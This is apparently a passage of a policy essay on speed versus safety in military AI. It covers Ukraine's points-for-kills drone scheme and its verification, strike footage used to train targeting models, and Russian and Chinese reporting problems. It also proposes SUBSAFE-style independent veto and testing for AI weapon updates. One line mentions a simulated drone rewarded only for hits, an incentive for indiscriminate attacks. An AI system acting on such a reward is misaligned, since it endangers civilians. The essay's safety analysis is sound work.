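The United States could have postponed its strike on the base in Minab without endangering its own survival. Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022 and rarely has time to wait. A flawed drone that arrives this month may save a position that would fall before a better drone was ready, so Ukraine has a stronger case than the United States for accepting technical risk.

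### Points for hits

Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus scheme, known as e-Points, gives a unit points for each confirmed hit. The unit spends them on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online catalogue run by Brave1, the government agency that devised the scheme. Mölling's *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* (2026) reports that soldiers receive no personal prize money and that the army's regular supplies continue alongside the scheme. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (2026) reports that units ordered equipment worth $1 billion in the catalogue's first year.

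The government classifies the current values, but officials and soldiers have told journalists many of them. These come from BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*, Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* and The Kyiv Independent:

| Result | Points |
|---|---|
| Killing an infantryman | 2 at first, then 6, then 12 from September 2025 |
| Capturing a soldier | Ten times as many as for a kill |
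| Killing a drone operator | Twice as many as for an infantryman, from April 2026 |
| Destroying a tank | 40, or 20 for damaging one |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | Up to 50, later up to 70 |

In April 2025 a Vampire heavy bomber drone cost 43 points, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. At that price, a unit would have needed 22 kills to buy one under the first set of values, but only four under the third.

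Crews respond to the point values. In June 2025, *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) described teams that had chased vehicles while Russian infantry advanced. Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the scheme as digital minister and is now defence minister, said kills doubled within a month after officials raised the value of a kill from two points to six. Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because Russia was sending more men forward in small groups, which was why officials raised the value.

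The new values also changed which mistakes crews are likely to make. A tank was once worth 20 infantrymen and is now worth between three and four, assuming the tank's value hasn't changed. Few civilian objects look like a tank, but a man on foot or on a motorbike may be a soldier or a villager. Most civilians have left the area closest to the front, which limits the danger there, but the danger grows if crews take the same habits to a town where people still live.

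No public account of the scheme mentions losing points for hitting a civilian or a friendly soldier. A crew that attacks a figure it can't identify may therefore earn 12 points if the figure is an enemy soldier and lose only a drone if not. The simulated drone had a similar incentive, because its trainers rewarded it only for hits. Courts and commanders can still punish a crew for a wrongful attack if they learn of it.

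The multiplier for prisoners has the opposite effect. Even if a crew is sure it could kill a soldier, trying to capture him earns more points on average if the chance of success is better than one in ten. War on the Rocks reports that evacuating a wounded comrade also earns more than killing an enemy. Officials can evidently choose to reward restraint and rescue with points.

### Who checks the videos?

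A unit must send at least two supporting videos for each claim, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). Analysts in Kyiv then decide whether the target was hit or destroyed, so the unit that wants the points doesn't make the final judgement on its own success. This is better than letting a programme office evaluate its own weapon.

dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted* reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said verifiers had rejected 40% of the targets some units claimed in April 2026. He has put auditors in command posts to review claims before they go to Kyiv. He also said that about 20% of hits go uncounted because nobody can confirm them, for example when a drone destroys a building with soldiers inside. The high rejection rates probably reflect both exaggeration by units and strict checking.

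The checks can lapse, as they did in December 2024, when one brigade reported more destroyed targets than the country's best-known drone units. In *Destruction rating*, the journalist Yurii Butusov found that the brigade had counted some deaths several times and listed an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed. Control of drone distribution was changing hands in Kyiv that month, and the verification team didn't know whom it answered to. Officials later deducted 300 points and let neighbouring units check each other's claims. This made lying harder, but Butusov noted that it also led units to compete for targets.

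Outsiders have reason to be careful with stories of fraud, because Russia spreads some of them as propaganda. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* describes a fabricated video about Ukrainian soldiers uploading fake strikes. Brovdi and Butusov are more credible because both support the scoring system and still admitted faults in it.

The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that requiring visual proof reinforces the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. That is plausible for the attacks that units submit. But a crew that mistakenly kills a civilian has no reason to submit the video for points, so the verifiers may see thousands of hits a day but few of the mistakes.

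### What the points leave out

Some of the strongest criticism comes from people who want Ukraine to fight better. Vitaliy Deynega, who founded a charity that supplies the army, complained that nobody earns points for holding the town of Pokrovsk or stopping the enemy from going around it. According to dev.ua's *With the weight of ePoints*, he wrote that priorities now come from a table of coefficients instead of the commander. One soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits, or attacked vehicles that were already disabled.

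Ryan O'Leary, an American who had commanded a company in Ukraine's army, argued in early 2026 that points for hitting infantry had drawn drone crews away from supply routes and enemy drone teams 10 to 40 kilometres behind the front. Russian drone units such as Rubicon were hunting the same kinds of targets on the Ukrainian side. Brovdi replied that his crews struck at an average depth of only 1.44 kilometres because corps commanders kept asking them to hit infantry, which made up 39% of their targets against a planned 30%. Another officer blamed Russian jamming, which stopped most Ukrainian drones from reaching the rear. *Combat commanders argue over why the front is faltering* (Gusiev, 2026) describes the dispute. If Brovdi and the other officer are right, crews would have hit too many infantrymen even without the points, although the points did nothing to discourage this.

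The scheme's designers have a good defence. Andrii Hrytseniuk, the head of Brave1, told The Washington Post that Russia had pulled its equipment back and was relying on small groups of infantry, so the values had to change too. Fedorov told the BBC that the scheme provides reliable data and motivates exhausted troops. Officials have also widened it to cover reconnaissance, supply and evacuation. In June 2026 the ministry announced a trial of guaranteed monthly drone deliveries, Mölling reports, which should help units in quiet sectors with few targets. These changes address many of the complaints about military priorities, but not wrongful attacks.

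### From strike videos to training data

Each verified strike goes into Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system, and the resulting data, including the footage, helps train AI models, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence in *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026). Fedorov said in March that millions of labelled frames were already being used to train software that finds targets in Delta. One such system, Avengers, flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026).

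Independent verification should make these labels more accurate than ordinary strike records, but their quality is still uneven. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that developers found labelling and cleaning the footage harder than collecting it.

A more serious gap may be a lack of pictures of things that weapons should not attack. Ukraine opened a training platform called Avengers Labs with five million frames, most of them from Delta. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* lists tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones among its contents. A model also needs many pictures of tractors, ambulances and people carrying shovels to learn what to leave alone. The platform may include them, but the published description mentions only targets.

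This matters beyond Ukraine because foreign partners can use the data. *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that they may train models on it but can't take the videos away. The restriction keeps allies coming back for new footage, which is a sensible aim for a country that depends on them. But it will also make it harder for a partner to investigate why its drone later attacks the wrong vehicle elsewhere.

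### "Test in Ukraine"

In July 2025 Brave1 invited foreign arms makers to try their products under wartime conditions. According to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*, a company can either run the trial itself, with access to front-line users, or hand over the product and receive a report. The first participant, the German company Diehl, tried a ground robot on a brigade's training ground. Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026) reports that by May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were testing, some at the front.

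The programme finds faults that tests elsewhere miss. Occam, a British start-up, brought drone software that had worked in early tests, but the European aircraft carrying it weren't suited to the front. Brave1 introduced the company to Ukrainian manufacturers, whose drones now carry the software.

Companies also want to say their weapons are used in Ukraine. A British trade official told Rozouvan, in *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*, that customers will ask whether a firm's technology is used there and, if not, why not. Saying yes helps sales even if nobody recorded what else the weapon hit. A drone's success against armoured vehicles on a battlefield that civilians have left is little evidence of how it would behave over farms where people are working.

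Sullivan objects that foreign companies get the data while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians are harmed by failures. He quotes the head of Brave1 advertising that companies don't have to wait months for testing permits. The objection is fair, but Ukraine has its own reasons to accept the arrangement. Its soldiers may get a useful weapon sooner, and they face a known danger without it. Their consent is a weaker justification for risks to villagers than for risks to themselves, and weaker still for risks to people in countries that later buy the weapon as "combat-proven".

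Ukrainian officials think Western firms are too cautious. Oleksii Vyskub, the first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian drones often get updates every three months, while many Western firms make changes only after long testing and review. He could think of only one Western company that could keep up. A safety review doesn't help if the drone is obsolete by the time it ends, but three months leaves little time to look for rare mistakes after each update.

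### Russia: jamming, bounties and false reports

Russia has the same operational reason as Ukraine to want AI in its drones, since software that can follow a target by itself can finish an attack after jamming cuts the pilot's link. Its Lancet drones carry Nvidia computing modules that recognise targets near the end of the flight. But the automatic lock-on reportedly malfunctioned in late 2023 and early 2024. In one video, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

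Both armies responded to such problems by building more drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't block the signal, so the pilot keeps control until impact. The pressure of combat favoured this safer design because unreliable AI was also missing its targets. It would not have favoured the safer design if the software had hit tanks reliably but occasionally hit a civilian car too. By May 2025, however, Ukrainian officers were seeing more Russian drones with some AI on board.

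Russia also rewards results, but in cash. It pays $2,400 for destroying a helicopter and $12,000 for capturing a Leopard tank, according to New York Times reporting cited by Firstpost. Cash gives a soldier a more personal reason to exaggerate than points toward the unit's next batch of drones do. There is no public information on how carefully Russian officers verify soldiers' claims.

They have poorer tools for doing so. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia was behind Ukraine in putting its battlefield data into one searchable system, and that the systems it had mostly served senior headquarters. Many Russian drone teams began as informal groups inside regular units, and their members might also have to join infantry assaults. The defence ministry has tried to bring these teams under central control. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May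 Degrade Russian Drone Operations* says this could make them less effective. Central control could bring common tests but also separate engineers from the pilots who notice what goes wrong.

False reporting about territory is better documented than false reporting about drones. In November 2024 Russia removed the general commanding its southern group of forces, and Russian military bloggers said that his officers had reported capturing villages near Siversk that Ukraine still held. A year later the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that Russian troops had taken Kupiansk. About three weeks after that, President Zelenskyy filmed himself at the entrance to the city. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* describes how some supporters of the war have used AI to alter videos of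 soldiers raising flags, to make the public claims look better.

None of this proves that anyone has falsified a test of an AI weapon, but an army whose generals can be wrong about who holds a city will probably struggle to learn how often a drone picks the wrong target. Complaining can also be dangerous. In September 2024 two well-known Russian drone operators died in an infantry assault after their commander broke up their unit. Before the assault they had recorded a video accusing him of misconduct, which caused such anger that the defence minister ordered an inquiry.

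### China: control from the top

China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have neither Ukraine's combat footage nor its daily experience of failure. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, in which specialists worried about scarce data, weak networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI in combat. These articles are useful because they were written for Chinese readers, but they aren't military orders. A specialist may stress a weakness to win research funding, and is unlikely to publish the faults of a weapon already in service.

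The PLA also has deadlines. Xi Jinping has set goals for its centenary in 2027 and wants its modernisation, including its use of AI, largely complete by 2035. China has not made public what the 2027 goals require of any particular weapon. A Chinese programme manager who asks for a delay may appear to be questioning Xi's timetable, rather than just annoying a superior as an American manager would.

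The PLA's suppliers are changing too. Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contract notices from 2023 and 2024 for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). The winners included many newer private companies and civilian universities, as well as the large state-owned arms makers. The notices seldom show how the PLA will test the products.

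Corruption in weapons buying is well documented, at least by the Party's own account. In 2023 the PLA's equipment department asked the public for tips about procurement offences going back to 2017. In 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu for bribery. He had run that department for most of the period before becoming defence minister. The effect on the weapons is much less certain. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel, but the claim came from anonymous officials and some outside experts doubted it.

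Chinese leaders have acknowledged false reporting as well. In March 2024 He Weidong, then one of the PLA's two most senior generals, called for a crackdown on "fake combat capability". The Party expelled him in October 2025, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other, Zhang Youxia. These cases may reflect power struggles as much as dishonesty, so they can't show how common fraud is.

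The PLA answers to the Communist Party, not the state. The Party demands absolute control, so it has a strong reason to distrust a weapon that might act without permission. This can favour safety, because leaders who fear losing control will want a way to stop an attack and may be slow to let software choose targets. In a 2022 paper for UN talks, China listed being impossible to stop as one feature of unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defined such weapons so narrowly that few real ones would meet the definition.

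The same wish for control can make faults harder to find. Suppose a crew discovers that its drone attacks tractors, and its report must pass through five levels before it reaches someone who can stop production. If each level has an 80% chance of passing the report on without softening it, that person receives the full warning only 33% of the time. Letting the crew report directly to the engineers would prevent most of this softening, but it would also let junior officers bypass their superiors.

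The desire for central control can even be a reason to automate. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, has described commanders who use information technology to bypass intermediate headquarters and direct units themselves. A leader who doubts junior officers' judgement or loyalty may prefer software that follows settings chosen in Beijing. This avoids political disobedience, but the software won't detect that a building on its target list has become a school.

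## Which arrangements have protected safety from other goals?

Some military programmes have kept up their safety standards for decades despite deadlines, tight budgets and rivalry with other states. The best known is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it in June 1963, less than two months after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board.

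The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in a shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning the tests could not hold up the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the others were similar, more than 400 joints were faulty, but the Navy let the submarine go to sea. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the exact cause of the sinking is unknown, but that at least one joint probably failed and flooded the engine room (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, 2003).

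### How SUBSAFE works

SUBSAFE aims only to keep the hull watertight and ensure that a flooding submarine can surface. Three separate offices share the work. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and quality, but can choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office audits both. Before sea trials, the manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of them can stop the process until someone resolves a problem. When managers complain that the rules will make them miss their targets, the rules still apply, according to *Engineering a Safer World*, a book by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson.

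The evidence has to be something another person can verify, such as a signed weld form or a pressure test result. Even a perfect weld doesn't meet the requirement without a record. After any repair to a critical part, a process called re-entry control requires new tests and signatures before the submarine returns to unrestricted operations. Audit teams of 20 to 30 people, most of them from other SUBSAFE workplaces, check the shipyards and contractors. The Navy's headquarters must also undergo audits.

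Admiral Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. WHRO (2023) reports that the Navy has lost only one since, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. The older figure includes many primitive boats, so a fairer comparison starts after the Second World War. Leveson lists three losses from 1946 to 1963, or one every six years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected about ten losses over the next 60 years, and the chance of having one or none would be about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the improvement, though better technology may account for some of it.

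The exception was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had put off its SUBSAFE inspections to shorten an overhaul. SUBSAFE had added to overhaul delays because its quality standards made parts such as seawater piping scarce. Leveson writes that one of Scorpion's own torpedoes most likely exploded, and Sullivan told Congress that SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss. Scorpion is evidence of two limits of the programme. Cold War pressure could override it, and it doesn't cover weapons, fires or the reactor.

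SUBSAFE's narrow scope also makes its most expensive checks easier for managers to accept, because they apply only to the parts that matter most. In 2005 USS San Francisco ran into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member. SUBSAFE is not meant to prevent navigation errors, but the pressure hull held and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

Sagan doubts that safety cultures survive competing interests, and SUBSAFE's history partly supports him. By the mid-1980s, people had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements, though the Navy noticed this decline before it led to a sinking. The Navy ordered an evaluation in 1984 and gave the safety office, one of SUBSAFE's three, its present independence in 1985. By then SUBSAFE had gone 22 years without losing a certified submarine, so the record can't show how much the three-way split contributes.

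One reason may be that the people in charge share the danger. Designers and senior managers, including those who work for contractors, routinely go on sea trials. Everyone at headquarters who does SUBSAFE work attends annual training, where they hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002 and lost the space shuttle Columbia less than six months later, which was too little time to change an organisation. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or would leave it relying on a backup, and more than 3,000 of these had waivers at any given time. SUBSAFE also allows waivers, but treats them as exceptions.

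### A safety system that pilots leave on

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saves fighter pilots who black out or lose track of which way is up. Software compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the jet is about to crash, the software rolls it upright, pulls it into a steep climb and gives control back to the pilot.

The designers of the Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked three requirements in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, as the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains.

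*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the Air Force Research Laboratory, estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes. If pilots left it on for 95% of flights, it would prevent about 93%. Suppose a more cautious version prevented every crash while it was on, but annoyed pilots so much that they switched it off for 30% of flights. It would prevent 70%.

Engineers tested what pilots would tolerate by having them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots accepted an automatic climb if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Engineers could then design to that limit instead of arguing about how much interference was reasonable.

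Lockheed Martin counts at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by Auto GCAS, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The count may be out of date, because an older company page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives the same numbers. That page also attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying into the ground.

Engineers began work on the system in 1984 and had a working version in the early 1990s, but the Air Force didn't put it into service until 2014. By 1996 the development money had run out, and the engineers had to look for foreign partners. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation to air-safety investigators, attributes the delay to distrust of automation.

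The Auto GCAS project recovered after the defense secretary ordered the armed services in 2003 to halve their accidents. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that an earlier study had counted crashes but not flying hours, so nobody could calculate a crash rate. He added the hours and estimated that every dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. A Pentagon safety council then provided $2.5 million to restart the work. Even though the system protected the Air Force's own pilots, it needed a safety target, a reliable measure and money from outside the fighter programme.

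Adding a safety system to a finished design can also be slow. Taiwan asked for Auto GCAS after a crash in 2018, but engineers first had to adapt the analogue flight controls on its older F-16s. Two pilots died, in 2020 and 2022, after apparently blacking out, and another F-16 that still lacked the system crashed into the sea in January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former instructor warned against blaming the latest crash on the missing system, because it wouldn't have worked if the jet's mission computer had failed.

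Designers of AI weapons can't simply copy the three ranked requirements. No pilot wants to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS conflicts with the mission only when it intervenes too early. But a check on a drone's target sometimes has to stop an attack that the commander wants. If "do not impede" came first, the check couldn't stop those attacks, which is when it is most needed.

The work on false alarms is easier to apply to AI weapon systems. Before the Minab strike, commanders overrode warnings about old records. They might have heeded a rarer warning that appeared only when a recent picture showed a new fence or entrance.

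### Twelve hours in Kabul

Ding's example of good practice in *Machine Failing* is Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software factory. Its planning tool assigned arrival and departure times during the August 2021 evacuation of Kabul, in which the military planned and directed 2,627 flights. The tool began to have trouble loading when there were more flights than it could handle, and Kessel Run's engineers fixed it within 12 hours. Liaison officers told the engineers what users needed, and the engineers tried out the changes in a separate test area before releasing them.

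The earlier effort to modernise this kind of software had gone badly. Lockheed Martin won the contract in 2006, and a decade after officials set the requirements, the developers still had limited contact with users. Ding thinks the Kabul repair would have been impossible under that approach.

Kessel Run shows that engineers can make changes quickly without skipping tests. But the tool wasn't a weapon, and Ding accepts that one 17-day operation can't establish a long safety record. A mistake might have left a plane without fuel from a tanker and forced it to land in a country that wouldn't accept its passengers. Ding also doubts that continuous updates suit systems with higher stakes, such as nuclear command.

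Everyone involved also wanted the software to work, and users could see when it didn't. The ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in August 2021 had no one to report the mistake on their behalf before the strike. Early contact with users therefore helps developers find confusing screens and slow software, but it is poorly suited to finding faults that harm only other people.

### What the three cases have in common

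| Feature | SUBSAFE | Auto GCAS | Kessel Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto outside the programme | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Safety measured and funded separately | A safety office with its own audits | An accident target from 2003, then money from a safety council | None reported |
| Early user involvement | Crews do some inspections, but engineers set the rules | Test pilots set the limit for early intervention | Yes, throughout |
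| A design that serves safety and the mission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The only feature clearly present in all three cases is a safety design that also helps the mission, since a submarine that surfaces and a pilot who survives can both return to service. Safety may have been protected partly because it conflicted with the mission less in these cases than it does in targeting.

Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft carriers, which researchers admired for their safety in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. In wartime, speed matters more. Dulac and colleagues argue that people won't always put safety first when goals conflict "unless there are safeguards to require this". SUBSAFE has the strongest such safeguard, because someone with no responsibility for the schedule can stop the work. AI weapons that search for their own targets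 probably need this kind of veto more than better contact with users, though we can't tell from three successes how often programmes with the same features fail.

### Checking a drone after each update

No office currently has that power over every new AI model in a weapon. The operational test office can report on a weapon but can't stop it. The White House's June 2026 memorandum made assurance, the work of keeping AI reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars. But according to Kane and Chaudhry, it named no office to do the work and provided no money for it. They add that in May the Pentagon went from one to eight advanced-AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

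A separate authority could follow SUBSAFE and require special approval only for changes inside a narrow boundary. For the tank-hunting drone, the boundary would contain the model that recognises targets, the confidence threshold, the limits on where and how long the drone searches, and the means of calling off an attack. Fitting a new battery gauge would need no special approval, but retraining the model would, as repairing a pipe does on a submarine.

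The authority would run the new model on pictures its trainers had never seen, including tractors, ambulances and burnt-out tanks, and compare the results with the old model's. It would check whether objects the model rates as 90% likely to be tanks are tanks nine times out of ten, and whether old faults had returned. It would then use test flights to check whether the drone stays in its search area and breaks off when ordered. The authority would keep a signed record for each version, so that investigators could find out what the drone was running and who approved it.

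The tests on pictures might take a night, but flights take longer. Suppose an army sends out 100 drones a day, and a new version destroys 85 tanks per 100 flights instead of 80. One update in 20 has a fault that makes the drone attack a wrong object on one flight in 50. Without a check, the army would take 30 days to notice, and there would be 60 wrongful attacks. That is an average of three per update. If testers can fly 100 flights a day and recognise any wrongful attack, the trade-off is:

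| Test flights | Delay | Tanks missed because of the delay | Chance of finding the fault | Wrongful attacks prevented per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 5 | 87% | 2.6 |
| 300 | 3 days | 15 | 99.8% | 3.0 |
| 3,000 | 30 days | 150 | Nearly 100% | 3.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first day of testing. The next two days trade ten tanks for 0.4 fewer wrongful attacks, which a country fighting for survival might reasonably reject. In peacetime no tanks are at stake, so the army has little reason to stop after one day. A day of flights would miss about 90% of faults that appear only once in 1,000 flights, so the authority would have to keep testing after release and be able to withdraw a version.

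A veto also needs an exception for emergencies, but exceptions can become routine. Under SUBSAFE, a technical authority outside the programme decides whether to allow a departure from the rules. An authority for AI weapons could work the same way, keep an officer on duty at night, and publish the number of exceptions.

The biggest obstacle may be finding enough staff. Sullivan told Congress that the command responsible for SUBSAFE had hired more than 1,000 engineers but grown by only 300, because so many others left, and that he worried about having enough in future. AI engineers are probably harder for the government to keep. Money needn't be an obstacle, because one per cent of the roughly $55 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous warfare would be $550 million, well above the $300 million a year it expected to save by cutting the test office.

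### Safety measures to put beside speed

The Pentagon's AI office could add safety measures to its monthly reports on deployment speed. They would work better if another office collected the data, since the AI office also ranks projects by speed. Each measure would also give people a new way to cheat:

| Measure | What it could reveal | How people could cheat | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects attacked per 1,000 attacks | A drone that attacks tractors | Avoid investigating doubtful strikes | None before an attack |
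| Near misses reported per 1,000 flights | Faults that haven't yet hurt anyone | Keep quiet | A few minutes per report |
| Share of warnings overridden | Commanders who approve old records without a new check | Turn the warnings off | None |
| Age of the latest picture of each fixed target | A base building that has become a school | Update the date without looking | About ten minutes per target |
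| Days from a reported fault to a tested fix | Programmes that leave faults for later | Close reports early | None |

The first two need denominators for the reason Mapes discovered. A unit that flies ten times as often will usually have more accidents even if it is safer. A rise in reported near misses can be a good sign if crews have become more willing to report them. Punishing units for high numbers would soon lead them to report fewer near misses.

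Looking at new pictures would take the most time. If each check took ten minutes, 20 reviewers could check 1,000 fixed targets in a little over eight hours. That is a small delay for a planned attack on buildings, provided someone has taken the pictures. A ten-minute check would be useless for a missile launcher that may drive away in five, so the rule should apply only to fixed targets.

### Do armed forces adopt trustworthy systems faster?

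The Pentagon would have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if safety helped AI spread faster. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing evaluation to meet the 30-day target for new models is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model, and then work around it, if nobody knows how it fails. The Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI rests on a similar idea.

*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the best evidence, a study of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. In the first year, trust in Auto GCAS was moderate at best, and some units flew with it off. Pilots then heard about the lives it had saved, and a video of it recovering an unconscious student's jet became famous among them. By the third year, trust was very high and nearly universal. Fliegerweb's *Auto-GCAS für F-35* reports that the F-35 got the system seven years earlier than planned. The US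 Navy is now preparing to install it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

This only partly supports the argument. The study had no comparison group, and the number of pilots who answered the survey fell from 142 to 77. Auto GCAS had also worked for about 20 years before the Air Force put it into service, so being trustworthy was not enough without funding and a chance for pilots to see it work.

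Trust can also cause new problems. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, warned that pilots might fly more aggressively if they expected the system to save them. They were particularly concerned about two arrows on the pilot's display that move together as a crash approaches. By the third year of the later study, pilots were using the arrows when strafing (diving to shoot at ground targets). That may be harmless, but the designers had assumed pilots would fly as they had before.

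People can also trust a dangerous system, as Patriot crews did in 2003. Pilots soon hear when Auto GCAS saves a colleague, but a drone operator may never learn that the last target attacked was a tractor. Researchers studying Auto GCAS shared data on its interventions, which had been little known outside the test programme. An army could similarly tell drone crews about wrongful attacks. Some crews might then fly the drone less, and under the Pentagon's AI strategy, lower use would count against the drone.
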